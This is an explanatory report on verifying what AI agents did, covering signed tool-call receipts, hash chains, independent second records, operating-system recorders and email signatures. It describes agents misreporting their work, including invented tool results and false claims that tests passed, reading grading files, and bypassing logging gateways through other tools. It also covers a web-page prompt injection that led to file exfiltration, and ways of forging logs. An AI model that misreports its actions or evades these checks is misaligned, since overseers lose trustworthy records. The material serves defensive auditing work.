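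No decision that reached a client was missing from the record in 70 runs with the database set to save each entry to disk first. The runs covered 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of fault. Writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and did not test power cuts. The guarantee covers only calls that go through this system, so an agent with another route to the payment service could still act without leaving a record.

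The log also contained permissions that clients never received or received too late. The system recorded decisions for 287 requests that got no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second limit. A logged permission for a refund therefore doesn't prove that the agent issued the refund.

### What the EU's logging rule requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems, but a company could comply and still be unable to settle the March claim. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and helping the organization that uses it monitor its operation.

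Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for or what product it is part of. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness generally would count, while one that only sends routine office email probably wouldn't.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI connected to products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the duties start generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterward, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

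Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the delay leaves a gap. Since August 2026, people affected by certain high-risk decisions, such as a refused loan, have had a right to an explanation of the AI system's role. But for about the first 16 months, the Act doesn't require anyone to keep the logs that could support the explanation.

Even once it applies, Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider largely decides how much detail to record, and authorities who request the logs get only what the provider chose to include. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specify a log of an agent's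 session.

Article 12 also doesn't require anyone other than the provider or operator to write a second record, so a log can comply and still not be enough to settle the March claim. Similarly, *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty and still fail to support the human oversight that Article 14 separately requires.

The Act also requires companies to keep only the logs under their control, and to keep them for at least six months. If an auditor asks in November about a decision made in March, the company may have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law requires it to keep the log longer.

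A technical standard could fill some of these gaps, but the Commission's request for one adds little. Mahale found that, for logging, the request only requires the standards bodies to cover the elements of Article 12, which itself leaves the contents of the logs open. The resulting draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing which events to log and on storing and protecting the logs, but none of its section headings mentions a record by an independent writer.

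Zhao wants such guidance to name a system other than the agent, such as a mail gateway, to record each type of consequential action, and to have its records routinely compared with the agent's. Buyers don't have to wait for a standard to ask a vendor which record of each action the agent does not write, and whether they or their auditor can obtain it.

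## Signing tool calls and comparing them with the report

If the harness signs a receipt for each tool call, a program can compare each statement in the agent's report with the receipts. This can expose a model that invents a call or misstates a result, but not an operator who falsifies the record.

### From the tool call to the comparison

Suppose a user asks about emails from Alice, and a search finds three. In NabaOS, the system that Basu describes, the check works as follows:

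1. The model requests an email search, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness hashes the search terms and the raw output. It also extracts the number of results, 3, and facts such as the sender and subject lines.
3. The harness puts all this into a receipt, together with an identifier, the tool's name and the time, and signs the receipt with its secret key.
4. It stores the receipt and gives the model the search output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
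5. The model replies, "You have five emails from Alice." It labels the statement as direct tool output and cites the identifier.
6. A checking program finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the five in the reply with the three in the receipt. They differ, so the program flags the statement.

The same lookup exposes other errors. If the model cites a search that never ran, no receipt has the identifier it gives. If the model reports that Alice sent nothing, the count of 3 contradicts it. The operator decides whether a mismatch blocks the reply or only adds a warning.

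The comparison covers only the facts that the harness extracts. If Alice emails to ask for a meeting and the agent reports that she wants to cancel the project, the sender, subject and count may all match, and someone would have to read the email to notice the error.

### How many errors it catches

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed replies in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 1,200 contained an injected error, such as "5 emails" in place of "3 emails", and 600 were correct. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct replies and added about 12 milliseconds per reply. The best alternative in the test, a classifier that uses only features of the reply, detected 68% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct replies.

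| Injected error | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | The reply cites a search that never ran | 94.2% |
| False absence | "Nothing found", although the search returned emails | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | The reply names the wrong sender | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | Five emails instead of three | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | "Alice is worried", as if an email said so | 82.3% |
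| Invented source | The reply cites a web page the agent never opened | 78.4% |

These figures are less exact than they look. Each type of error has 200 cases, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates, which is 87.2%, not the reported 91%. Each rate would also be a multiple of 0.5% if it came from a single test of 200 cases, but none of them is. They may be averages over several runs or models, but the paper doesn't explain this.

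NabaOS missed about 6% of the invented calls, which is also odd, since a missing receipt is easy to detect. Its weak point is probably working out which number or call a sentence refers to. For example, the checking program sometimes misread large numbers in Chinese, which counts them in units of ten thousand.

Part of the method depends on the model labeling its own claims. Models supplied the labels in 85% to 92% of replies, and NabaOS treats every claim in an unlabeled reply as having no evidence. A model that labels a guess as tool output can get the guess past the check on inferences. The checks on invented calls, counts and false claims of absence still work without labels.

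Real errors may be subtler than those a researcher inserts into correct replies. The check cannot detect wrong data from a tool, because the harness signs whatever it receives. Of the claims that NabaOS marked "Fully Verified", 1.3% were false, mostly for this reason. That rate would be higher with less reliable tools.

### A count that the signature doesn't cover

Basu writes that changing a receipt's result count would invalidate its signature. The formula printed in the same paper doesn't bear this out:

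signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

HMAC is a standard way to compute a short tag from a message and a secret key. This formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts, the two fields that the checking program compares with the reply. Anyone who could edit the stored receipts could change the count from three to five without knowing the key, and the signature would still verify. The checking program would then accept "five emails from Alice". A model that only writes text can't do this, but an agent that can change files on the same computer might.

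One fix is for the checking program to ignore the stored count and recount the emails in the raw output. The signature does cover the hash of that output, so the program can first confirm that the output is unchanged. But the operator then has to keep the output, which may mean storing private emails.

Signing the whole receipt is simpler, and the specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires it. The agent software described in ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* is based on Basu's paper but computes the tag from the tool's name, its arguments, the time and the full result. Under that formula, nobody without the key could change the result and still have a valid receipt.

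Signing a whole receipt requires a fixed format. A program could write the same facts as {"count":3,"tool":"email"} or as {"tool":"email","count":3}, and the two texts have different hashes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) warns that two systems could record what appears to be the same event but hash different texts. The usual solution is a canonical form, which fixes the order of the fields and how each value is written.

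### Using a genuine receipt for the wrong claim

A signed receipt can still be attached to a claim it doesn't support. For example, the model might cite an earlier search that did return five emails. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Actions with Receipts* by tying each receipt to the exact words of the claim, their position in the answer, the source passage and a hash of all the steps that led to the answer.

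In tests, the design detected 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions, such as evidence moved from one claim or run to another. It caught 99% of the cases where a receipt was moved between claims. A less strict design, with a citation and a separate log, caught 18% of these, and giving both the same run number raised this only to 23%. Creating and checking the receipts took about 2 milliseconds per run.

Even a correctly attached passage may not support the claim, so Hu and colleagues test support separately. Their simplest rule accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the passage. It ignores single characters, so it would treat "Alice sent 5 emails" and "Alice sent 3 emails" as a perfect match. The rule accepted all 16 test claims designed to exploit it. A stricter rule that also compares numbers and names and looks for contradictions wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a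 larger test.

### Signatures that an outsider can check

HMAC uses the same key to make a tag and to check it. If a vendor gives a customer the key so that she can check her receipts, she can also make receipts. If they later disagree about a payment, each can accuse the other of forging the receipt, and a court can't tell from the tag which of them made it. If the vendor keeps the key to itself, the customer has to trust the vendor that the receipts are valid.

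*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) acknowledges this weakness in its gateway, which decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. The gateway holds the users' keys, so it could produce a valid tag for a message that a user never sent. It also issues receipts as QR codes, which only someone with the key can verify. Verification still worked 94% of the time on average after handling such as compression, cropping and screenshots.

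The receipts from ZeroClaw Labs are even harder to use in a dispute, because the key exists only in the computer's memory and changes whenever the software restarts. After a restart, nobody can check the old receipts. They are meant to catch a model that invents results while the software is running, and they add less than a millisecond to each call.

A public-key signature, like the bank's in the RSA example, lets the customer check a receipt but not forge one, and the vendor can't easily disown a receipt it has signed. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* therefore requires public-key signatures that people can check offline. The vendor can still sign a false receipt or issue none, so a signature from the service that received the call is stronger evidence.

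The customer also needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the log. Otherwise a forger could sign a false log with a new key and supply the matching public key.

Both sides can also sign the same record. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format that lets the caller add its own signature. Neither side alone could then produce a record with both signatures. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

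### Calls that failed and calls that never ran

A receipt for a tool call doesn't necessarily mean that the call succeeded. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that records whether each call succeeded. The program sits between the agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It signs each receipt with a private key that it keeps out of the agent's process and removes from the settings it passes to the tools. If the key is in a file, the program needs its own user account, because other software on the computer might otherwise read the key.

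| What happens to a payment call | Recorded as executed | Recorded as successful |
|---|---|---|
| The tool completes it | Yes | Yes |
| The tool runs and returns an error | Yes | No |
| The tool rejects it before running, for example because the account number is missing | No | No |
| The tool crashes partway through | Yes | No |

In all but the first case, no receipt for a successful call supports the claim "I paid the invoice." After a rejected call, the agent can correct the account number and try again. After a crash, the payment may have gone through, so someone should check with the bank before the agent pays again. The program classified all 40 calls correctly in a test of these four cases. It treats any call with an unfamiliar error as having run and failed, so a call marked "executed" may not have run.

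The program then checks the agent's reply. A small language model looks for claims of completed actions, skipping negations, hypothetical statements and quotations. For each claim, the program looks for a receipt showing that the right kind of action succeeded on the same target. For example, "I deleted report.pdf" needs a receipt for a successful deletion of report.pdf. Unlike NabaOS, this method doesn't require the agent to label its claims.

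On 250 prepared replies, Epistemic Guard caught 118 of 122 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 13 of the 128 other replies, an accuracy of 93.2%. It took a median of 18 milliseconds. But 100 of the 250 replies came from chats without tools, where Epistemic Guard only had to detect a claim that the model had done something.

On a harder test with real tool calls, Epistemic Guard caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 correct replies, which lowered its accuracy to 76.7%. Six of the false alarms involved tools with unfamiliar names. The other seven involved replies that honestly reported a failure, in the form "I attempted X, but it failed". Two larger language models that judged the same replies had accuracies of 80.0% and 65.0%, neither significantly different from Epistemic Guard's.

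False alarms matter more when false reports are rare. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 replies are false. At the rates in the live test, Epistemic Guard would flag about 48 of the false replies and 363 of the correct ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right. At the rates that Basu reports for NabaOS, about 46 flags would be right and 38 wrong. Maxwell accepts the extra false alarms because each only triggers an automatic retry, while a missed false claim can corrupt later work.

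As with NabaOS, a tool that reports a false result still gets a valid receipt. The agent can also bypass the program if it has another way to act, such as direct access to the command line.

### What a zero-knowledge proof can establish

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof can show that a particular language model produced a particular output. This would expose a provider that charges for an expensive model and secretly runs a cheaper one.

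A proof that the model computed an output from a given input doesn't show that the output is true. If the search returns three emails and the model writes "five", the proof is still valid, because the model did compute "five" from that input. Basu considers this the most serious objection to using such proofs to check an agent's claims.

Basu also objects that the proofs take minutes per query, though they are getting faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token, or word fragment, from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model and 2.4 seconds to check it. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and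 86 for Google's Gemma 3.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that covers an agent's whole transcript, including its tool calls. Proving one run of a coding assistant took 99.7 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds. The proof ties each tool result to an authenticated source or program, so the provider can't invent a result, as it could if it only signed a receipt. The method suits a later audit better than a conversation because proving a run takes so long.

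Proofs about a single number are already fast. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system that lets one agent prove to another that an order is within a limit without revealing the amount. The proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check.

The agent first publishes a commitment, which hides the amount and which the agent can't change later. For an amount v, the commitment is C = vG + rH, where G and H are public points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number that hides v. If the limit is 1,000 euros, anyone can compute 1,000G − C, which is a commitment to 1,000 − v. The agent then proves that this hidden number lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. For an order of 900 euros the number is 100, so the proof works. For 9,000 euros the proof fails, because the number would be −8,000, which in this arithmetic becomes a number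 far above the range.

However, the proof does not tie v to the real order. An agent with an order for 9,000 euros could commit to 900 and still produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. The preferred solution is to create the proof next to the database that holds the order and have the database system sign the commitment, so the agent never handles the amount.

### Linking entries in a hash chain

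Signing each receipt separately doesn't reveal a deletion, because the remaining receipts are still valid. A hash chain links each receipt to the one before it. Suppose an agent pays 900, 950 and 400 euros. In a toy version, each entry's hash is 5 times the previous hash plus the amount, divided by 97, keeping only the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Amount | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
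|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0 | 0 × 5 + 900 = 900 | 27 |
| 2 | 950 | 27 | 27 × 5 + 950 = 1,085 | 18 |
| 3 | 400 | 18 | 18 × 5 + 400 = 490 | 5 |

The second payment should have been 590 euros, so the vendor changes the entry to that amount to hide the mistake. A customer who repeats the calculation now gets 27 × 5 + 590 = 725, which leaves a remainder of 46, but the log still has 18. If the vendor replaces 18 with 46, the mismatch moves to the third entry, which still gives 18 as the previous hash.

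The vendor can then fix that entry too. The calculation is 46 × 5 + 400 = 630, which leaves 48. The hashes are now 27, 46 and 48, and every link is correct. A customer who has only the log can't detect the change, but one who saved the original final hash, 5, will see that it doesn't match the new one.

The vendor needs no secret for this, since anyone can compute a hash. Signing each entry would stop an intruder who lacks the key, but not a vendor who holds it. (The toy hash has only 97 possible values, so a forger could also look for a different amount with the same hash. With SHA-256 that isn't feasible.)

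An operator can keep a verifiable chain without storing private data forever. Kodathala computes each entry's hash from hashes of the messages, not the messages themselves, so the chain still verifies after the operator erases an old message.

### Keeping the latest hash elsewhere

Anchoring means storing the latest hash where the operator can't change it. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested what anchoring adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained that event's hash. Sealing the events in batches, each with its own hash, exposed these changes too.

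In a fork, the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is internally consistent, so checking one doesn't reveal the other. The chain and the batches both missed all ten forks, but comparing the versions with hashes anchored on a public blockchain exposed every fork.

Anchoring more often costs more but leaves less time to rewrite recent events. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and estimated prices for a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain, assuming one event per second:

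| Events per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

On Ethereum's main network, the middle option would cost about $6,885. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test, so the added delay is closer to 27 microseconds than to the paper's 48. Either delay is negligible compared with the time it takes to call an outside service.

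*Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges that a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain, if the vendor and customer can agree on one in advance. The vendor could even email the latest hash to the customer every evening, so the customer could detect any later change to that day's entries. Whichever method they choose, somebody has to notice if the hashes stop arriving. The customer also needs a copy of the log, because a hash can't restore lost entries.

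An anchored hash shows that a record existed in its present form by a certain time. Brömme points out that compromised software could leave out the real message and anchor a harmless substitute.

The aiAuthZ gateway records every decision to allow or refuse a tool call in a hash chain on a separate computer that the agent can't access, so someone who takes over the agent can't edit those entries. Whoever controls the gateway could still rewrite the whole chain. The gateway provides its latest hash on request, but Kodathala leaves it to the operator to store that hash elsewhere.

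Each decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds, which is probably too short to include waiting for a disk to save the entry. That wait prevented losses in Shaw's crash tests.

By default, the gateway only permits the call and leaves the harness to carry it out. So, as with the refund permissions in Shaw's log, an entry doesn't show that the agent paid the invoice.

Some calls may never reach the gateway. When Kodathala tested two harnesses that still had their own tools for commands, files and web access, the model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway. An operator can prevent this by disabling the tools or blocking every network connection except the one to the gateway. The strongest protection is to keep the passwords for outside services only on the gateway, so that an agent that bypasses it can't log in.

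## Keeping a second record outside the agent's software

A gateway can log only the calls that reach it, and a signed log contains only what the harness wrote. A second record can cover what both miss if a separate program makes it at points the harness can't bypass, such as the harness's connection to the model. Dai and colleagues built such a record and compared it with the logs of five coding harnesses.

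### Sixteen frameworks without an outside record

The researchers first examined 16 open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three kept a log that they only added to, and one of those logs had a checksum that the framework computed itself. In normal use, 14 of the 16 either kept no lasting record of a session or kept one but rewrote or deleted parts of it.

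Language models did this examination by reading the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that passed. People rechecked some of the audit's other findings, but not this one.

The 28 falsified logs described earlier all passed their hash-chain checks, so a hash chain would be easy to add but would not be enough. The logs came from aider, one of the five harnesses, and either lacked the model's reply or ended with an invented statement that every test had passed.

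### What readers miss

To test whether a careful reader could still notice that a log is false, the researchers ran the five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, twice each, and gave the 140 logs to three language models. Each log came with the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code. The models identified the fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when given only the finished code.

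The researchers then removed, rewrote or added one entry in each of 115 logs, and asked the models whether anyone had tampered with the logs. Twenty people judged the same logs, giving three verdicts on each copy.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Genuine logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

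Gemini had a high detection rate but raised so many false alarms that its verdict would be of little use. Cruder forgeries might be easier to spot, since the researchers refined theirs over five rounds, until Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably tell the altered copy from the original when shown both.

Omissions are especially hard to notice. When asked whether aider's logs were faithful accounts, Sonnet 5 flagged as doubtful 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged more of the faithful logs (11 of 14) than of the incomplete ones (8 of 14). Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 logs with the invented test result, but when asked only what had happened in those runs, it quoted the invented result as the agent's own statement every time.

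The models also overstated how much of their evidence was independent of the agent's own words. Gemini classed 96% of the passages it cited as independent, but only 41% were. Sonnet 5 overstated the share by 18 percentage points and DeepSeek by 46. A user who asks a second model to review an agent's log shouldn't rely on that model to judge whether the evidence is independent.

### Where the second record is made

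A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so the researchers recorded both. They placed a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the harness and the model to save every request and reply. Another recorder, between the harness and the operating system, logged each program that started and each file that changed.

Both wrote to a database table that accepts new rows but no edits. The rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest hash. Another program copied the harness's log as it grew, so any later edit to the log would be detectable.

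The recorders help only if the harness can't bypass them or write to their table. In the strictest test, the researchers therefore blocked every network connection except the one through the proxy and did not allow the harness to write the recorders' entries. No harness made an outside connection in any of the 84 runs.

### Comparing the records in both directions

A program splits the records into units, such as one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool. It looks for each unit of the second record in the harness's log, which reveals omissions. It also looks for each unit of the log in the second record, which reveals inventions. A made-up run shows one of each:

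| Entry | Second record | Harness's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model proposes a change to the code | Present | Present | Match |
| The model says it hasn't run the tests | Present | Missing | Omitted from the log |
| The model says every test passes | Missing | Present | Invented in the log |

Someone who read only the log would conclude that the change worked. A rewritten entry usually looks made up, because the new text matches nothing in the second record.

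The comparison needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code for each log format, and someone has to keep these rules up to date. According to *Soei* (2026), a design for monitoring coding agents, the formats change without notice.

It also needs exemptions, because a harness legitimately logs some text that it never exchanged with the model in that form. The researchers defined the exemptions by the structure of the log rather than by its wording, which a forger could copy. A false entry can still escape detection if it falls under an exemption.

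| Test | Alterations found | Genuine logs wrongly flagged for inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out logs from five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions chosen beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| Rules fixed before the runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Same rules, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The figure of 1 in 115 is too favorable, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those logs. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the harness logs the last tool output of a run but never sends it to the model, so the output never reaches the proxy.

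For a cleaner test, the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before running three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions. Of the 84 genuine logs, the check for inventions flagged none and the check for omissions flagged 15, all of which were missing tool calls. To make sure the rules weren't too lax, the researchers also compared 199 genuine logs with the second record of a different task, and the program flagged every one.

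The result for the other two harnesses is slightly less clear-cut. The researchers had finalized their scoring script in advance, and it found only 47 of the 56 alterations because it couldn't properly read one harness's database. After decoding the database, they found 52.

The human and model readers judged a different set of altered logs. In that set, the comparison found 98 of 115, but the program could also see the unaltered copy. Each altered log also contained only one change, made by a script, so the researchers tried a more capable forger, a model that knew the rules. It found one kind of fabrication that the comparison accepted, but after a one-line repair, all 50 of its further attempts failed.

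### Tool calls missing from genuine logs

The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. As described earlier, SWE-agent rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the calls nor the rejection. In SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 (9%) are missing from the logs. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because the model sent several at once and 14 because they contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

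How often this happens depends on the model. The researchers judged 4 of 28 SWE-agent logs misleading with Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

Rejected calls don't run, so they change no files. Their absence from the record matters more to someone investigating what an agent tried to do, for example whether it tried to delete a database before taking a safer step, than to someone checking what it changed.

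### When both records contain the same false result

A record of model traffic shows what the harness sent to the model, which may be false. In the experiment mentioned in the first section, the researchers made a harness, mini-SWE-agent, report to both the model and the log that a failing test had passed. The proxy saved the false result too, so its record agreed with the log.

The operating system still had evidence of the failure. When a program ends, it returns an exit code, a number that is normally 0 for success and something else for failure. The test program had returned a failure code, but the harness's log showed a pass. Comparing the two exposed the false pass in all 11 runs where the harness had a failing result to replace, and it raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

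The agent fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 modified runs anyway. In the other two, Sonnet 5 correctly answered from the harness's log alone that the fault remained. When it also had the second record, it wrongly answered that the agent had fixed the fault, because the false test result appeared there too. Extra evidence can therefore mislead a reader who doesn't know which part to trust, so a program should compare the records.

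An exit code shows whether the program reported success, but not what the program printed or whether the test was any good.

### What the second record can't settle

The last tool output of a run is a weak point. In the test with GPT-5.5, the comparison missed only one rewrite, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in that output. It missed the change because of the same exemption that prevented most of the false alarms. An exit code could expose such a change, but not a change to the details of the output. This matters because an agent often runs a final test just before it reports that the work is done.

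The operator could also alter the second record, because whoever owns the database can remove its protections and rewrite it. The model provider's stored copies provide a further check, because the operator can't change them. They matched every call in the main GPT-5.5 test, and the comparison gave the same findings with the provider's copies as with the proxy's. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. Every copy it returned matched, but roughly a quarter of the calls couldn't be checked this way. The copies also cover only the exchange with the model, not exit codes or file changes, so they would reproduce the false test result from the mini-SWE-agent experiment.

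The recorders also miss anything that happens elsewhere, such as whether the bank moved the money after the payment tool returned "paid".

Dai and colleagues tested only coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, and they acted as the operator in every test. An agent that runs for days would produce far more data and more unusual log entries, which could raise the number of false alarms.

Keeping a second record adds modest overhead. The record needs at least 1.08 times as much storage as the harness's own log. The researchers' copy took 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the copying program saved each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call, which takes seconds. The system is about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for each format.

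A user who runs the harness on her own computer can set up a second record herself. If a vendor hosts the agent, the customer would have to ask the vendor for that record and for the provider's copies to check it against.

### Recorders in the operating system

Other researchers have built more detailed recorders that work at the operating-system level. These recorders capture what happens inside a tool call, which even an accurate agent log leaves out. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The agent's log contains one successful command, but the operating system's record shows that the script also opened a private key and connected to an unknown server.

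AgentSpy runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records the files, programs and network connections used by the agent and everything it starts. Fixed rules then flag suspicious events, such as a program reading a private key. In tests on five tasks that included a malicious script, the agent carried out the harmful action in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy flagged 14 of them. It raised no alarm in the other 7 runs or in 25 runs without the malicious instruction. All four misses came from the same task, in which the script changed a setting inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. Five tasks are too few to give more than a rough estimate of how often AgentSpy catches harmful actions.

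These records can also reveal behavior that a correct result hides. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test in all three runs. In six of them, the agent had read the files used to grade its work.

A list of opened files doesn't show which lines reached the model, so checking a claim like "I read all 100 files" also requires a record of what the model received.

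*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its recorder uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It captures the agent's messages to and from the model in unencrypted form, along with the programs, files and network connections that the agent uses. It links an action to a message if they occur close together in time, mention the same file or address, or belong to the same family of processes (running programs). In one trial, text planted in a web page made an agent send a system file to an outside server, and AgentSight recorded every step from the page to the transfer. The evidence is three such case studies, so AgentSight's error rate is unknown.

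AgentSight can lose track of delayed actions. If an agent schedules a script to run in an hour and then exits, the operating system's scheduler starts the script, so the script doesn't belong to the agent's family of processes. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, solve this by labeling each exchange with the model and passing the label on to every program, file and connection the agent touches. When the scheduler later opens the script, the label links the script to the original request. This worked in two case studies, but Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated events or fail to spread to related ones.

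*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also traces actions through files, but does not record what the agent and the model exchange. Its recorder can show that a later program used a file the agent wrote, but not which request led the agent to write it.

| Recorder | What it records | Slowdown | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpy | Programs, files and network connections | None that the test could detect | Harmful changes inside the permitted folder |
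| AgentSight | The same, plus messages to and from the model | 2.9% on average | Delayed actions by unrelated programs |
| AgentLoupe | The same as AgentSight, plus labels | 4.5% to 8% | Unknown, since error rates are unmeasured |
| Agent-Warden | Programs and ordinary files | 0.2% to 3.5% | Network connections and messages to the model |

All four depend on an intact kernel. An agent with administrator rights might be able to switch the recorder off, so the user should run the agent under an account without those rights.

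*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an agent does on their own computers. It presents PunkGo, a "sovereignty kernel" meant to keep this record. The name can suggest more independence than PunkGo has. PunkGo is an ordinary program, separate from the operating system's kernel, and it relies on the agent's reports instead of observing the agent. The agent runs a command itself, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the submission's format but not whether it is true.

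PunkGo takes about 1.3 milliseconds to record an action, and it makes later changes to the record detectable. When Zhang edited a stored entry, the entry's hash no longer matched the log. Someone with administrator rights could still rebuild the entire log, a case Zhang leaves outside the design's scope. The log also omits actions that PunkGo refuses, so it wouldn't show that an agent had tried to change a forbidden file. As a future step, Zhang suggests comparing the agent's submissions with an operating-system record, which would give PunkGo the independent evidence it now lacks.

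## Getting receipts from the service that received the action

A recorder on the operator's computer can show that the agent asked the bank for a payment, but not what the bank did next. The bank knows because it handled the request, and it is normally independent of the agent and the operator. Figuera compares a service in this position to the iPhones that locate Apple's AirTags. The tags have no internet connection, so any iPhone that passes one reports the tag's location, encrypted so that only the tag's owner can read it.

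### Opening the service's own record

The simplest way to use this evidence is to log in to the service and look. A user can open the sent-mail folder on the provider's website, or a shop's order history, in a browser the agent doesn't control. Ash's owner found the supposedly deleted email this way.

A separate login keeps the agent from faking the page, but not from changing the data behind it. An agent that can send email often has permission to delete it, so it could write to the wrong person and then remove the message from the sent folder. It may also be able to add a message that was never sent, because many mail programs send a message and save the copy in separate steps. If the agent manages the mailbox, it could delete or fake a shop's confirmation email in the same way. The shop's order history is usually harder to alter.

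Some providers let the user allow an agent to send mail but not delete it. In a company, an administrator can check the provider's delivery log, which someone with ordinary mailbox access normally can't edit. A user who has neither option can ask Dana for her copy of the email, which the agent can't reach.

### Signatures that email already carries

Dana's copy probably has a signature. Under a standard called DKIM, the sending mail server signs each message with a private key that belongs to a domain, such as example.com. The domain's owner publishes the matching public key in the internet's directory of domain names. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) defines the signature as the domain's claim to "some responsibility" for the message and keeps the signer's identity separate from the supposed author's.

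If the signature on Dana's copy is valid, a server with the domain's key signed that text and attachment, and nobody has changed them since. If the agent reported sending the final contract but Dana has a draft, the valid signature shows that she didn't swap the file. Dana has to supply the original message, because forwarding it can break the signature. The user's own sent copy usually lacks the signature, since the server adds it when the message goes out.

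The signature doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the email, or where the server delivered it. Postbox Services' *DKIM2* explains that DKIM covers the body and some headers but not the envelope, the delivery instructions that name the actual recipient. So anyone who obtains a signed email can resend it to other people with the signature intact. An operator that runs its own mail server holds the signing key, so it could sign an email it never sent.

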